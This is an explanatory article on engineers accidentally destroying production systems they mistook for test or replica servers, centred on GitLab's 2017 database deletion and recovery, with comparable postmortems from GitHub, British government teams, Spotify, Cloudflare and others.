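# Human engineers destroying production systems they mistook for test or replica servers

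## How can a command meant for a test system reach the live one?

Organisations that run software for the public usually keep several copies of it. Real users depend on one copy, staff test changes on others, and some are kept ready in case the live copy fails. A wrong-environment error happens when someone runs a command that would have been correct on one of these systems but takes effect on another. The error does the most harm when the command is destructive, meaning that it deletes or overwrites data and nobody can undo it from within the system.

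The best-documented case is from GitLab, a company that hosts software projects. In January 2017, an engineer there wiped the live server's database while meaning to wipe the standby server's. GitHub, the British government and the internet company Cloudflare have published accounts of related errors. Engineers call such an account a postmortem. It describes an incident, its causes and the changes the organisation plans to make. Most of what outsiders know about these errors comes from postmortems, so the record leaves out organisations that chose not to publish them.

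### Production and its copies

The live system is called production. The Office of the Public Guardian, a British government agency, describes production as the system its users access, and it holds the real data. Software passes through other systems first, and the British government's guide *Working in pre-production environments* lists three kinds. Programmers build and experiment in development environments. An integration environment combines all their work to check that the parts function together. A staging environment closely mimics the live site, and most testing happens there. Teams vary the names and number of stages. Here, "test environment" means any copy where people can try changes without harming users.

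*GOV.UK's environments (integration, staging, production)*, which covers the British government's website, uses "environment" to mean three things at once: a self-contained running instance of all the programs, the cloud account and network that host it, and its settings. The three normally match, but many of the accidents begin when one of them belongs to a different environment, for instance when a program on a test machine picks up a production setting.

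Engineers deliberately make test systems resemble the live one. *X. Dev/prod parity*, one of The Twelve-Factor App's principles for building web software, explains why. A programmer may prefer to work with a lighter database such as SQLite while the live service runs on PostgreSQL. Small incompatibilities between the two can then let code pass every test but fail for users. The principle therefore recommends running the same type and version of each component everywhere.

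Some organisations also copy production data into staging. Hackney Council's *Production Data in Staging* explains that the London borough does this because its analysts need data with the same structure as the real data, and inventing it would be complex and slow. The council accepted that staging would then need the same security as a production system. According to GOV.UK's *Environment data sync* page, scheduled jobs overwrite staging with production data every night and the integration environment every Monday, which also automatically tests whether the backups work.

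This is good engineering, but it has side effects. One is that a faithful copy is hard to tell from the original. GOV.UK lets people reach the staging version of its site only from its own network addresses, or over a private connection to them, so that nobody links to a staging page by mistake. Another is that destructive operations become routine. Staging has its entire database replaced every night, while the same operation in production would erase everything users had done since the last backup. The same people also tend to work on both systems. GOV.UK leaves sensitive details in its staging data because only staff with access to production can enter staging. This is sound reasoning about confidentiality, but it means that everyone who can work on staging can also get into production.

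### Primary and replica

A second kind of copy, the replica, is part of the production system. PostgreSQL's *Appendix M. Glossary* defines the primary as the server that is the authoritative source of the data, and a replica as a database that maintains a copy of some or all of that data. Engineers also call a replica a secondary or standby. It lets more people read the data at once and keeps the data available if the primary fails.

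The primary records every change in a journal called the write-ahead log and streams that log to the replica, which replays the changes in order. Logical replication sends a chosen subset of changes in a more abstract form, while physical replication sends file changes verbatim. A physical replica's data directory, the folder that holds practically the whole database, therefore has the same structure as the primary's, and usually the same path.

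Repairing broken replication can require deleting data. If a replica falls too far behind, the primary may already have discarded part of the log that the replica still needs, and someone then has to rebuild the copy from the beginning. The usual tool for PostgreSQL is pg_basebackup, which copies the primary's files in the same layout. According to Arch Linux's *pg_basebackup* manual page, any existing target directory must be empty. An engineer therefore starts by deleting everything in the replica's data directory, which is harmless as long as the primary still has all the data. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes its engineers at this step, working with two servers whose names differed only in that one began with db1 and the other with db2.

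The danger is greatest while the replica is being rebuilt. The replica has no usable copy during that time, so a deletion on the primary leaves neither server with the data.

### What decides where a command lands

An engineer might delete a database's data directory with, for example, `rm -rf /var/lib/postgresql/data`, in which "rm" removes files, "r" includes everything inside the folder and "f" suppresses requests for confirmation. The command doesn't name a server, so it runs on whichever one the terminal window is connected to. An engineer who means to clear a replica for a rebuild will destroy the live database if the window is connected to the primary. A colleague who read the command before the engineer pressed Enter would find no mistake in it, because the mistake is in the choice of window.

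The target binding is whatever determines which system a command reaches. For "rm", it is the open session, which connects the terminal window to a particular machine. For other commands, it may be a configuration setting, a credential (a password, key or token that grants access to a system), or a default that applies when the person doesn't specify a system.

A setting can also direct a command to the live system, as happens with test suites, the collections of automatic checks that programmers run on their code. Many suites begin by deleting their database and creating it afresh, so that each run starts from a known state. Good practice keeps the address of that database out of the code. The Twelve-Factor App's *III. Config* requires everything that differs between staging, production and a developer's machine, including database addresses and credentials, to be stored in environment variables,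 which are named values that a program receives from its surroundings when it starts. The code then stays identical everywhere. One benefit is that a team could publish its code at any moment without revealing a password. The drawback is that nobody can tell from reading the suite which database it will delete.

In 2010, an engineer at GitHub, the code-hosting company, was upgrading the system that runs its tests automatically, and a configuration error pointed that system at production. GitHub's *Today's Outage* recounts that the test suite then destroyed and re-created the production database, as it had done to the test database before every earlier run.

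### Three routes to the error

There are three ways a person can be misled about which system a command will act on, and a check that catches one can miss the others.

First, the person may be working in a different session from the one they think they are in. The simplest case is a terminal window connected to the wrong server, but the same mistake can happen with web pages. Staff of the British government's hosting platform accidentally ran a program in production that was meant for deleting development environments. The deletion pages for the two looked identical, and team members often had several of them open in browser tabs, according to *Incident Report* (2016).

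Newer tools can keep a system selected even after the engineer closes the window. Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure from written descriptions, keeps separate "workspaces" for separate systems, and the command `terraform destroy` removes the infrastructure in the active workspace. In the Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2020-02-12* (2020), an engineer who was deleting old clusters (groups of machines that work as one) ran that command without being fully aware which workspace was active. It removed the worker machines of a cluster that the team was using. Terraform could re-create the machines from their description, though no tool could have re-created data that had no other copy. The team resolved the incident in 22 minutes.

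The same platform had a worse incident seven months later. Kubernetes, the software that managed its clusters, sends commands to whichever cluster the current "context" names. The Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2020-09-21* (2020) describes how a script for deleting a test cluster ran while the context was set to the live one. Among other things, the script deleted the component that lets in users' traffic, and the team needed more than three hours to restore everything. A context is strictly a saved setting, but it counts here as a session because, like a login, it stays in force across commands until somebody changes it.

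2i2c's *Incident report August 12 2025* (2025) describes how an engineer at the organisation, which runs computing hubs, deleted one hub's "prod" namespace (the compartment holding its live service) while working on a different, new hub. The hub with the deleted namespace was inaccessible for about an hour, though no data were lost. An engineer can tell from a label like "prod" that a system is live, but not which system it is.

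The second route is a wrong setting, where the person may know which machine they are on but an address, credential or default sends the command elsewhere. GitHub's accident is the model case, because anyone who checked the machine's name would have seen that it was the test machine. A command can also reach the wrong database when every address is listed correctly, if the software selects the wrong one. In the forum thread *"rake test" wipes my development database*, a programmer using Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, had given the test and production databases clearly different entries, but the test command deleted the development database's tables. The command behaved correctly when the programmer put RAILS_ENV=test in front of it.

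"The Twelve-Factor App" advises managing each configuration variable independently instead of bundling variables into named groups such as "test" and "production", because the groups multiply as a project grows. Independent variables are easier to scale, but they are presumably also easier to mix up, so a program could end up with the name of one environment and the database of another.

A wrong default is harder to notice than a wrong value, since the person has typed nothing that could look wrong. The clearest account is Jones's *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025*, in which the usual error is reversed because the engineers meant to change production. They were replacing the credentials that Cloudflare's storage service used to reach its own disks. They left the option `--env production` out of two commands, so both used the default environment and the new credentials went to a development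 copy. With no reason to think production lacked the new credentials, the engineers deleted the old ones as planned, which locked the live service out. For 67 minutes every attempt to store data failed, along with about 35% of attempts to read it. During the outage the team issued another set of credentials and left the option out again. Six minutes later they found the cause in production's release history, which showed that the credentials had gone to the wrong place.

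The third route is a shared resource, where something labelled "test" also serves production. The engineer is in the right session and connects to the intended address, but production uses what is there too. In the simplest case, a project lists one database under two names. The standard Rails configuration file used to warn against this, because running the tests erases the database listed under "test", so a project must never list its development or production database there.

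Probably more often, live work gradually comes to depend on something created for testing. GOV.UK's integration environment is officially for testing, with no guarantee that it will be available. But content editors in several government departments use it to preview certain changes, as a workaround for a missing feature, and other people train on it. Because of these uses, it keeps its data for a week, while staging keeps its data for a day. GOV.UK's engineers want to end the previews there so that all real use happens in production. Until they do, an engineer who trusted the label and wiped integration midweek could destroy work that its users never considered disposable. The same can happen with a disk, storage folder or password that someone created for a test and a live service later came to need. In such cases, checking the machine's name or address does not help, because the engineer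 has to know who else depends on the resource.

### Where the category ends

An operator error that takes down a live system belongs here only if the command would have been correct on the system the person had in mind. Many such errors don't meet this condition.

A mistyped command is not a case of mistaking one system for another, because it is wrong wherever it runs. *Tale of 'metadpata'* (Ocytko and Roccia, 2024) describes how a single mistyped character brought down the online shop of the retailer Zalando. Commands that name the wrong target on the right system don't count either. At the software company Atlassian, a team that wanted to delete an old app from customers' sites passed on the sites' identifiers instead of the app's, and a deletion script accepted them. In February 2025, a Cloudflare operator responding to a report of one phishing site took an action so broad that it disabled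 the company's whole storage service. Deliberate damage is also excluded, because a saboteur knows which system the command will reach.

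## What happened at GitLab in January 2017?

In January 2017 GitLab's public hosting service, GitLab.com, ran its PostgreSQL database on two servers. The primary, db1.cluster.gitlab.com, handled all the load, and db2.cluster.gitlab.com was its only replica. Late on 31 January, an engineer repairing the replica deleted almost the whole database on db1, thinking he was clearing a practically empty directory on db2.

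GitLab (2017) published a first account the day after the incident, while the recovery was still under way, and a postmortem on 10 February. Its engineers also kept live notes in a public document, and zph (2017) saved a copy, *Database Incident*, in the early hours of 1 February. Yorick Peterse, the engineer who deleted the data, has since written about that day under his own name. The accounts give the same order of events but differ on some of the times and on what Peterse thought he was deleting. GitLab gave its times in UTC, an hour behind the Netherlands, where Peterse lived.

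### The hours before the deletion

Peterse spent part of the day on a plan to spread the database's load over several servers. He was testing it in staging and wanted recent data there. A scheduled job copied production's data to staging at 01:00 every night, but at about 17:20 he made a fresh copy by hand. He used LVM (Logical Volume Management), Linux software for managing disks, to take a snapshot, which records a disk's contents at one moment. According to the live notes, the staging work was going badly. The first copy from one server to another was estimated to take 20 hours, and Peterse needed help from a colleague who was off that day.

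Then spam began to overload the production database, at about 19:00 according to GitLab's postmortem or 18:00 according to its first account. Many users couldn't post comments, and at 21:00 the database stopped accepting changes for a while, which caused some downtime. The engineers blocked the spammers' IP addresses and deleted their accounts. They also removed a user whose repository was being used as a free file-distribution service, with 47,000 IP addresses signing in to the same account.

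Some of the load came from GitLab's own software, which was deleting an employee's account and everything attached to it. A troll had reported the employee for abuse, and a colleague had scheduled the removal by mistake. The employee notes in GitLab's *Removal of users by spam should not hard delete* that the account behind the report was ten minutes old, and asks GitLab to hide deleted accounts for a period such as 48 hours before erasing them, so that staff can undo a mistake. The deletion removed the wrong person's data from the intended system, so it was not a wrong-environment error.

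At 22:00 an alert warned that db2 had fallen too far behind db1, by about 4 GB. Simon Riggs, a PostgreSQL developer, argued in EnterpriseDB's *Dataloss at GitLab* (2017) that such a lag is normal at times and that restarting replication was probably unnecessary. But he wrote this on 1 February, before GitLab reported that db1 had already discarded parts of the write-ahead log that db2 still needed. GitLab kept no archive of old log files, so its engineers had to rebuild db2 from the beginning.

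Peterse had told colleagues that he was going to stop for the night, since it was nearly 23:00 his local time, but he stayed because of the replication problem.

### Two deletions of the same directory

One of the engineers first wiped db2's data directory, /var/opt/gitlab/postgresql/data. This was the right command on the right server, but it left the only current data on db1.

The next step was to run pg_basebackup on db2 to copy everything from db1. It hung, and after a few tries it reported that db1 had no free replication connections. Peterse raised the limit on db1 from 3 to 32 and restarted PostgreSQL, but it failed to start because of an unrelated setting that allowed 8,000 user connections. That setting had caused no trouble since May 2016. He lowered it to 2,000 and db1 came back. According to one entry in the live notes, this sudden failure caused much of the frustration that evening.

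Working on db1, the primary, was a normal part of these repairs. To fix the replica, Peterse had to change settings on the primary, then go back to the replica and try again. GitLab did not record how many terminal windows he had open or when he last switched between them.

With db1 running again, pg_basebackup no longer reported connection errors, but it made no visible progress. It printed nothing useful, even with the option meant to make it report what it is doing. One of the engineers ran it under strace, a tool that lists a program's requests to the operating system, and learned only that it was waiting for something.

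pg_basebackup was working normally. Before it copies anything, it requests a checkpoint on the primary, in which PostgreSQL writes changed data from memory to disk. By default the primary does this slowly, to avoid overloading its disks. Riggs said the wait was usually about four minutes, and another GitLab engineer said it could take up to ten. Until the checkpoint ends, pg_basebackup writes nothing on the replica, so an engineer checking the disk there will see no progress either.

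According to the first account, Peterse suspected that pg_basebackup was failing because the data directory existed, even though it was empty. According to the postmortem, he suspected that the earlier attempts had left some files in it. Either way, he expected to delete almost nothing, as would have been the case on db2, but he ran the deletion on db1.

He stopped the command at 23:27 according to the live notes, rounded to about 23:30 in GitLab's postmortem. By then only about 4.5 GB of roughly 300 GB remained. GitLab's two accounts differ slightly on how fast he reacted. In the first, he noticed the mistake a second or two after starting the command, while in the postmortem he stopped the command a second or two after noticing. A colleague quoted the command in the live notes as "rm -Rvf", where the "v" makes "rm" print the name of every file it deletes. GitLab did not say what alerted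 him, but it may have been the stream of file names from a supposedly empty directory.

Peterse was not the engineer on call that night. GitLab's chief executive, Sid Sijbrandij, recalled in Increment's *the benefits of transparency* that Peterse went straight to the company's chat rooms and told everyone he had made a big mistake. The monitoring alarms went off several minutes later.

The day after the postmortem, the PostgreSQL developer Banck proposed in *gitlab post-mortem* that pg_basebackup should mention the checkpoint, instead of waiting silently, when users ask for detailed output. Magnus Hagander, who had seen a number of people confused in the same way, added the change to PostgreSQL on 26 February. Tomas Vondra doubted that it would prevent mistakes like GitLab's, because "it's waiting" gives users little reason to conclude "we need to remove the directory". Vondra also pointed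 out that if the directory had contained files, pg_basebackup would have failed immediately with an error instead of waiting. Robert Haas replied that GitLab's other mistakes were no reason to leave this problem unfixed.

Haas seems right that the message was worth adding. If Peterse had known that the program was waiting for a checkpoint, he would have had no reason to delete anything again. But the missing message explains only why he wanted to clear the directory on db2, not why he ran the command on db1.

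### Why no backup was available

Sijbrandij first suggested in the live notes that the engineers try to undelete the files, but a colleague ruled it out. Another asked whether they could rescue files that PostgreSQL still had open. Peterse answered that PostgreSQL doesn't keep all its files open, and that Azure, the Microsoft cloud service GitLab used, removed deleted data quickly.

GitLab could then recover the database only from backups, but none of the four backup procedures listed in its postmortem could restore it as planned.

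The standard backup was a daily export by pg_dump, PostgreSQL's export program, which GitLab stored with Amazon. The storage folder turned out to be empty. The database ran on PostgreSQL 9.6, but the backup job used pg_dump 9.2, which stopped with an error because of the mismatch. GitLab's installation package included both versions and chose between them by reading a file in the database's data directory. The backup job ran on an application server, which had no such directory, so the package defaulted to 9.2. A default also supplied the wrong value in the case of Cloudflare's misdirected credentials.

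Peterse had led the move to PostgreSQL 9.6. In GitLab's *How is team-member-1 doing?* (2017), the company's production lead recommended him for promotion and praised the upgrade as free of glitches. The backups had presumably been failing since that upgrade. GitLab also deleted old backups automatically, so the last good copies would have been deleted while new backups were failing.

The backup job sent an email whenever it failed, but the emails didn't meet DMARC, a standard that mail servers use to detect forged senders, and the receiving server rejected them. The job had no other way of reporting errors, so GitLab's staff couldn't tell that it was failing every night.

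Azure could also take snapshots of whole disks. GitLab had switched these on for the servers that held users' code but not for the database servers, because it assumed that the other backups were enough. Disk snapshots might not have helped much, because restoring one could take hours or days if it belonged to a different storage account. In one earlier case it had taken more than a week.

The last planned way to recover was to switch users to the replica, but GitLab's engineers had emptied it earlier that evening. Even a replica 4 GB behind would have been a far better starting point than anything GitLab had left.

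### Recovery from the staging copy

The only remaining data was what GitLab had copied to staging from LVM snapshots. The snapshots worked, but GitLab made them for testing and had never meant to rely on them in a disaster. The nightly job had made one almost 24 hours before the deletion, and Peterse had made the other at 17:20.

The second snapshot limited the loss to about six hours of data. It existed only because Peterse wanted fresh data for his load-balancing test. GitLab would have lost about 16 more hours with only the nightly snapshot. InfoQ's *Fatigue, Spam, and Lack of Backups Take down GitLab.com* (2017) attributed the second snapshot to chance. Peterse writes in *What it was like working for GitLab* that he is not sure what would have happened without it.

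Restoring production from the staging copy was slow because GitLab, to save money, ran staging on slow disks, which the cloud provider limited to about 60 megabits per second. GitLab says the copying took around 18 hours. That figure must cover most of the recovery, since the engineers attached the staging data to db1 at 00:55 and had the database working again by 17:00, about 16 hours later.

The staging copy also differed from production because it had been prepared for testing. GitLab removed all webhooks, the settings that make it notify other companies' systems when something happens in a project, when it loaded production data into staging. This kept tests from sending real notifications. To restore the webhooks to production, the engineers built a second database from the original snapshot and imported them from there. They also had to correct the address where the software sent error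 reports, because the restored copy still used staging's. Returning the database to its 17:20 state also brought back the spammers they had removed that evening.

GitLab's database numbers its records in order. The restored copy was missing hours of records, so it would have reused numbers that other systems had already received. To prevent this, the engineers moved every counter forward by 100,000.

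GitLab.com was publicly available again at 18:14 on 1 February, between 18 and 19 hours after the deletion. Peterse remembers the recovery taking about 24 hours. GitLab streamed the recovery live on YouTube, to as many as 5,000 viewers at a time.

The company estimated that it had lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and about 700 new user accounts. The code survived because GitLab stored it separately from the database. GitLab could therefore use the surviving code to restore projects created after 17:20, but without their issues or merge requests (proposals to add code). Customers who ran GitLab on their own servers lost no data.

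GitLab gave three different times for the end of the lost period. The postmortem's opening says the loss ran from 17:20 to 00:00, but its section on the impact gives the end as 23:30. The first account gives 23:25. The two earlier times fit the time of the deletion. GitLab may not have taken the site offline until midnight, and some users' changes may have kept reaching the damaged database until then, but the company did not explain the difference. The lost period was a little over six hours by the two earlier times and six hours and forty minutes by the latest.

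### The question missing from the "5 Whys"

GitLab analysed the causes with the "5 Whys", a technique in which investigators ask why a problem happened, then ask why about each answer until they reach something they can fix. GitLab did this twice, once for the outage and once for the slow recovery.

GitLab's first explanation was that someone had accidentally removed the primary's database directory instead of the replica's. Replication had stopped, and rebuilding it required an empty directory. The rebuild was manual and not properly documented. GitLab traced the replication failure to load from spam and from the removal of an employee's account. The account was removed because the tool for abuse reports made it too easy to overlook who was being reported.

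The first answer includes two facts, that an engineer deleted a database directory and that he did it on the wrong server, but GitLab's second question was only about the deletion. The later answers therefore explain why someone was deleting a database directory that evening, but not why he mistook db1 for db2. A better tool for abuse reports might have prevented this incident, but replicas fall behind for many reasons, and the next rebuild would have given someone the same opportunity to confuse the two servers.

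GitLab knew of some conditions that may help explain the mistake. The servers had similar names and matching paths, and the repair required work on each machine in turn. The engineers also had no written procedure to follow. Sijbrandij told Increment that this was because they were not yet dealing with an outage, only with a replica that had stopped copying.

The analysis of the slow recovery is much better. GitLab traced the missing backups through the version mismatch and the rejected emails, then asked why nobody had tested the backups regularly. It found that nobody was responsible for them, so its planned changes included giving one person ownership of the safety of the data.

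Most of the fifteen entries on that list concern backups and recovery, but one is about telling servers apart. It calls for a change to PS1, the setting that controls the prompt, which is the short text a terminal shows before each command. This change was already among the to-do items in the live notes in the early hours of 1 February, so the engineers suspected the prompt well before anyone wrote the formal "5 Whys" analysis.

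According to GitLab's *Update PS1 across all hosts to more clearly differentiate between hosts*, Peterse's prompt on db1 read `yorickpeterse@db1:~$`. It had the same colours in staging and production and showed only the first part of the server's name. The document proposed using bold red for production and yellow for staging, and showing more of the name, such as "db1.cluster" or "db1.staging".

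This would fix a real hazard, because staging had its own db1 and the old prompt looked the same on the live database server and its test copy. Peterse had been working in both environments that day. But GitLab lost its data because he confused db1 with db2, and both were production servers. The new prompt would have been red on both, and the old one already showed which of the two he was on, though a longer name might have made him check again.

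### GitLab's case for recovery over prohibition

Near the end of the postmortem, GitLab said it would concentrate on recovering from disasters and on making it more obvious which server an engineer is using. It would not try to stop its production engineers from running particular commands. It gave the example of replacing "rm" with a safer version, which protects against someone accidentally running "rm" on important data but not against a corrupted disk or the many other ways of losing data. GitLab's ideal was an environment where people can make mistakes and recover quickly with little or no harm, which requires them to practise recovery regularly.

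In the live notes, an engineer suggested banning "rm -rf" on the database's data directory, but was unsure whether this was feasible, or even necessary once GitLab had proper backups.

Much about the incident supports GitLab's view. The deletion took seconds, but the length of the outage and the amount of data lost depended almost entirely on which copies happened to exist and how fast the disks were. If a disk on db1 had failed at 23:27, GitLab would have been in much the same position, and no rule about "rm" would have helped.

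EnterpriseDB's article describes one option between good backups and a ban on commands. Riggs noted that engineers normally manage replication with scripts, and that a script could check whether it was running on a standby before it did anything. Riggs thought this would have caught the error. Such a check still lets engineers delete a data directory, but stops them if they are on the wrong server. It is also little trouble compared with a day of downtime, and it prevents a loss that even an hourly backup would only reduce. Riggs had an interest in the matter, since the article recommends repmgr, a tool that Riggs's company maintained.

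But the check would have worked only if Peterse had used the script. By 23:30 he had stopped following a procedure and was testing a guess about a program that seemed stuck, and people in that position tend to type commands directly. A script that handled the whole rebuild, including the wait for the checkpoint, might have kept him from reaching that point. GitLab's plan to improve its written instructions for replication was a step toward such a script, but the list contained no check of the kind Riggs described.

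GitLab did follow through on recovery. By the time it published the postmortem, it was taking LVM snapshots every hour and had a public page showing the state of its backups. That page showed that the latest pg_dump backup was three days old, because GitLab ran those backups on a replica and was still rebuilding its replicas. GitLab's *Automated testing of recovering PostgreSQL database backups* proposed starting a server once a week to restore the latest backup with the same tools an engineer would use and check that the main tables contained data. Seven months after the incident, engineers were still doing at least some of this by hand, and GitLab's *Backup Appreciation Day 2017-08-31* (2017) shows that they did so on a recurring date.

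GitLab has since gone well beyond that plan. It now restores its main database automatically every day to test the backups, and runs disaster recovery drills every quarter. According to GitLab's *Database* page, it also archives the write-ahead log continuously, so engineers can return the database to any moment in the past 14 days, including just before a mistaken command. Its targets are a full recovery from backup within eight hours and, if a primary fails, at most 60 seconds of lost data. GitLab's *Incident review for 2022-11-30* describes a later outage in which a production component was deleted. The databases recovered once engineers had reinstalled it.

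## How have other organisations made the same mistake?

Postmortems from two parts of the British government, a university and several software companies describe the same kind of error. Most are shorter than GitLab's, and some omit the most important detail here, which system the engineer thought they were changing. In some cases the engineer was in the wrong session, and in others a setting or default pointed to the wrong system. Resources shared between test and live systems played a smaller part, mostly by making recovery harder.

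### Wrong sessions

The team behind the British government's hosting platform regularly created and deleted development environments. At 13:30 on Friday 3 June 2016, someone ran the deletion program on production instead. In *Incident Report*, the team blamed the environments' identical deletion pages. The obvious reading is that this person mistook one browser tab for another, though the team didn't say so outright.

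Sixteen minutes later every application on the platform was down. The harm was slight because the platform hosted only test and demonstration applications at the time, and their owners could upload the code again. Production was completely down for 46 minutes, but the team told users to wait almost three days because the rebuilt platform had a fault and nobody thought finding it was worth working through the weekend.

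The team decided to remove the ability to run destructive programs in any environment meant to last. It also looked into making the pages for those environments look different and requiring a second proof of identity before anyone could delete stored data.

Fibery, which makes software for planning and developing products, tells its story as a short comic play. Two developers in Warsaw were setting up a new cluster for American customers. The steps that had worked for the European cluster failed on the new one, so they studied the European configuration to find out why. When that didn't help, they agreed to delete the new cluster and start again. While one was getting tea, the other opened the list of "stacks" (groups of cloud resources that can be deleted together), selected production instead of the new cluster, and clicked the delete button.

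The monitoring alarms went off within a minute. A colleague asked the developer whether he was the cause. He said no, then realised 14 seconds later that he was. Fibery doesn't explain why he picked the wrong stack, but the two developers had just been comparing the European setup with the new one, so he may have had production's details in front of him. Peterse had similarly been working on both of GitLab's database servers.

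Rebuilding production would have meant repeating the setup that had just failed, so the developers moved all customers to another European cluster, which the company used for testing and internal releases. The service was back after about two and a half hours. Fibery listed "Never delete a production cluster" twice in its actions, followed by protection against deletion and a better recovery procedure. The developer doubted that being more careful would help, since he tested and deleted things constantly.

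In September 2020, a script for deleting a test cluster ran on the Ministry of Justice's live cluster. It deleted the monitoring and logging that engineers use to diagnose failures, along with the component that lets in users' traffic. The team first restored that component and the two others it needed, and services began to return. One group of services stayed unreachable because their address records still pointed to the deleted entry point. The records listed the wrong owner, so the software that normally updates them couldn't do so until the team corrected them by hand. The ministry's report describes these repairs but lists no change to prevent a repeat.

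An engineer at the music company Spotify made a similar mistake with almost no effect on listeners. In *How Spotify Accidentally Deleted All Its Kube Clusters with No User Impact*, Xia (2019) described deleting one of the company's three production clusters, which had 50 machines and ran dozens of workloads. The slides for the talk show a cluster labelled "test" beside the production clusters at the moment Xia realised the mistake. Xia presumably meant to delete the test cluster, though the slides don't show how the mix-up happened.

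Xia could not stop the deletion once it had begun. Restoring the cluster took three and a quarter hours because the creation scripts had bugs, the instructions were incomplete and partly wrong, and the process had to start from the beginning whenever it failed. Listeners noticed nothing because Spotify still regarded Kubernetes as a trial and had told its teams to move only some of each service's running copies there. The other copies stayed on ordinary virtual machines and received all requests once engineers had restarted the system that programs use to find each other. If Xia had made the same mistake after the move was complete, listeners could have been affected.

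### Wrong settings and defaults

In 2010, GitHub's misconfigured test system destroyed and re-created the production database. GitHub had a current backup, but one very large table, which held the events shown on users' dashboards, slowed the restoration so much that the engineers skipped it. They brought the site back with blank dashboards and planned to restore the events gradually over the following days. They were also restoring newly created users and repositories, but warned that other changes made since the backup might be lost, such as updates to the status of pull requests (GitHub's term for merge requests).

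GitHub's first planned change was to block the test machine from reaching production machines, so that a wrong address in the settings could not connect it to one. It also decided to start keeping the database's log of changes, so that a future restoration would lose less data.

In March 2019, engineers at the University of Cambridge accidentally overwrote live data while testing a backup restore. The university runs GitLab's software for its own developers, and the engineers were automating an improvised process for restoring its backups. According to the university's *GitLab Data Loss Incident Report* (2019), a programming error changed the default target of a restore from "test" to "production". The engineer who had made the change then tested the process without noticing the new default, and an older backup replaced the live site's database, code repositories and stored software images.

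The site became slow and returned errors, which should have warned the engineers, but they blamed everything on an unrelated surge in load that was causing the same symptoms. Several colleagues were away at an event, so those present were dealing with both the surge and the restore test. They took several minutes to notice that data were missing.

The report gives inconsistent dates for the accident. Its summary puts it at about 14:15 on 28 March, but its impact section lists the lost data as running from 16:09 on 28 March to about 14:05 on 29 March. A restore on the 28th could not have erased work done the next day. The University of Cambridge's *Data loss incident* (2019), a notice posted on the day of the accident, gives the date as Friday 29 March. The summary is therefore almost certainly a day early, and the live site lost about 22 hours of work.

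Contrary to the notice to users, there was a later backup, from 13:54 on the 29th, shortly before the accident. The engineers had seen a backup with a late timestamp but couldn't tell whether it held the site from before or after the restore, partly because they were still developing the backup process. By the time they worked this out, about an hour after the accident, users had probably begun to rebuild their projects, and a second restore would have overwritten that work too. The university instead loaded the later backup onto a separate site, from which users could copy their work back by hand. Only about 11 minutes of data were missing from both sites.

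Within days the University of Cambridge removed the default, so engineers must name the target of every restore. They must then type the name again, and the process stops if the two don't match. The university also planned to require a full backup before any further work on disaster recovery.

Resend, which sends email for other companies' software, lost every table in its production database in February 2024. Kinoshita (2024), in *Incident report for February 21st, 2024*, attributed the loss to a command that was pointed at the wrong database during a migration, a change to a database's structure. The outage affected all users for about 12 hours because the first two attempts to restore the data failed. Some users permanently lost five minutes of data. Resend planned improvements to local development, which suggests the command was meant for a database on a programmer's own machine. It also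 planned more frequent recovery tests.

GitLab had another accident in November 2022, almost six years after it lost its database. An engineer doing routine development work on a local machine started a task that removed a program called Consul from production. The software that keeps GitLab's database available depends on Consul, so practically all traffic to the site failed, about 13 million requests by the company's count. Monitoring alerts went off at once. The engineers first examined the database software, which wasn't responding, and from there found that Consul was missing. Reinstalling it was fairly quick, but required manual work that GitLab's deployment tools did not make easy.

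GitLab blamed "unexpected tool behavior" in a well-known open-source tool, which it didn't name. This happened when the tool's context changed from local development to production while the engineer was deploying or undoing a change. GitLab didn't explain in its review what changed the context. If the engineer had selected production earlier and forgotten, this was a wrong session, and if the tool selected it without being asked, it was a wrong setting. The phrase "unexpected tool behavior" makes the second more likely. GitLab was already working on one project that would reduce the need to deploy to production from engineers' own machines and another that could give engineers read-only access by default.

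Cloudflare's engineers had the opposite problem in March 2025, when they sent production's new credentials to a development copy and then deleted the old ones. Failures took an hour to appear because the deletion spread slowly through the storage system. They then increased gradually, and according to Jones, the engineers suspected that the new credentials were spreading slowly too. This theory was reasonable, but it led them to look in the wrong place. They had judged whether the change worked by the service's overall health, when they could have checked which credentials production was using.

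Cloudflare now records the last few characters of the credentials in use, and its engineers must compare these with the new credentials before deleting the old ones. They must also change credentials through a release tool that requires them to specify the environment. The company had expected at least two people to check each step but had never written this down, so it added the rule to its procedures.

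### Live services that relied on test systems

Fibery's customers ran into a second problem hours after the company moved them to its testing cluster. Just after 02:00, some reported that their accounts had become read-only. The service that checks customers' licences relied on Fibery's own account, where the company kept its customer records, and that account had gone down when the testing cluster became production. The developers found the cause by 03:00, but the colleague they needed to deploy the fix was asleep, and the problem lasted until 08:05. The live licence service had depended on the testing cluster, and apparently nobody thought of this that evening.

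The fault that kept the British hosting platform's users waiting over the weekend also came from testing. The platform uses components called buildpacks to prepare uploaded code, and tries each in turn to find one that suits. On the Monday, the team found a test buildpack at the top of the list, where it stopped the platform recognising any application that didn't specify its own. One of the team's tests had presumably put it there, since the team resolved to stop running tests that change platform-wide settings. *Incident Report* acknowledges that users whose applications did specify a buildpack could have returned after 46 minutes, but the team didn't know this when it told everyone to wait.

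At Spotify, a shared resource contributed to further deletions. A month after the first accident, Xia and colleagues were describing their clusters in Terraform, partly so that nobody could delete one by mistake again. An automatic build checked each change before the team merged it. The team didn't know that these builds were modifying state that the live clusters shared. It then merged two changes in the wrong order and lost a cluster. The first attempt to re-create the cluster failed because the process lacked permissions, and granting different ones changed Terraform's record of the clusters again. The incident lasted from 20:00 until 05:00.

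The Spotify case fits less closely than the others because nobody ran a command meant for another cluster. The team wrongly believed that a review build only checked a change, when it could also affect the live system. Spotify later made these builds fail if the preview of a change contained words such as "destroy". With practice, its engineers also learned to restore a larger cluster in an hour.

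### Two outages with an uncertain cause

Some well-known outages resemble wrong-environment errors, but the official accounts don't give enough detail to tell whether they were. One began on 24 December 2012 at the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) and affected its load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic among a customer's servers. AWS's *Summary of the December 24, 2012 Amazon ELB Service Event* (2012) explains that a developer inadvertently ran a maintenance process against production data. The process deleted part of the record of how each load balancer should work, including which servers it should send traffic to.

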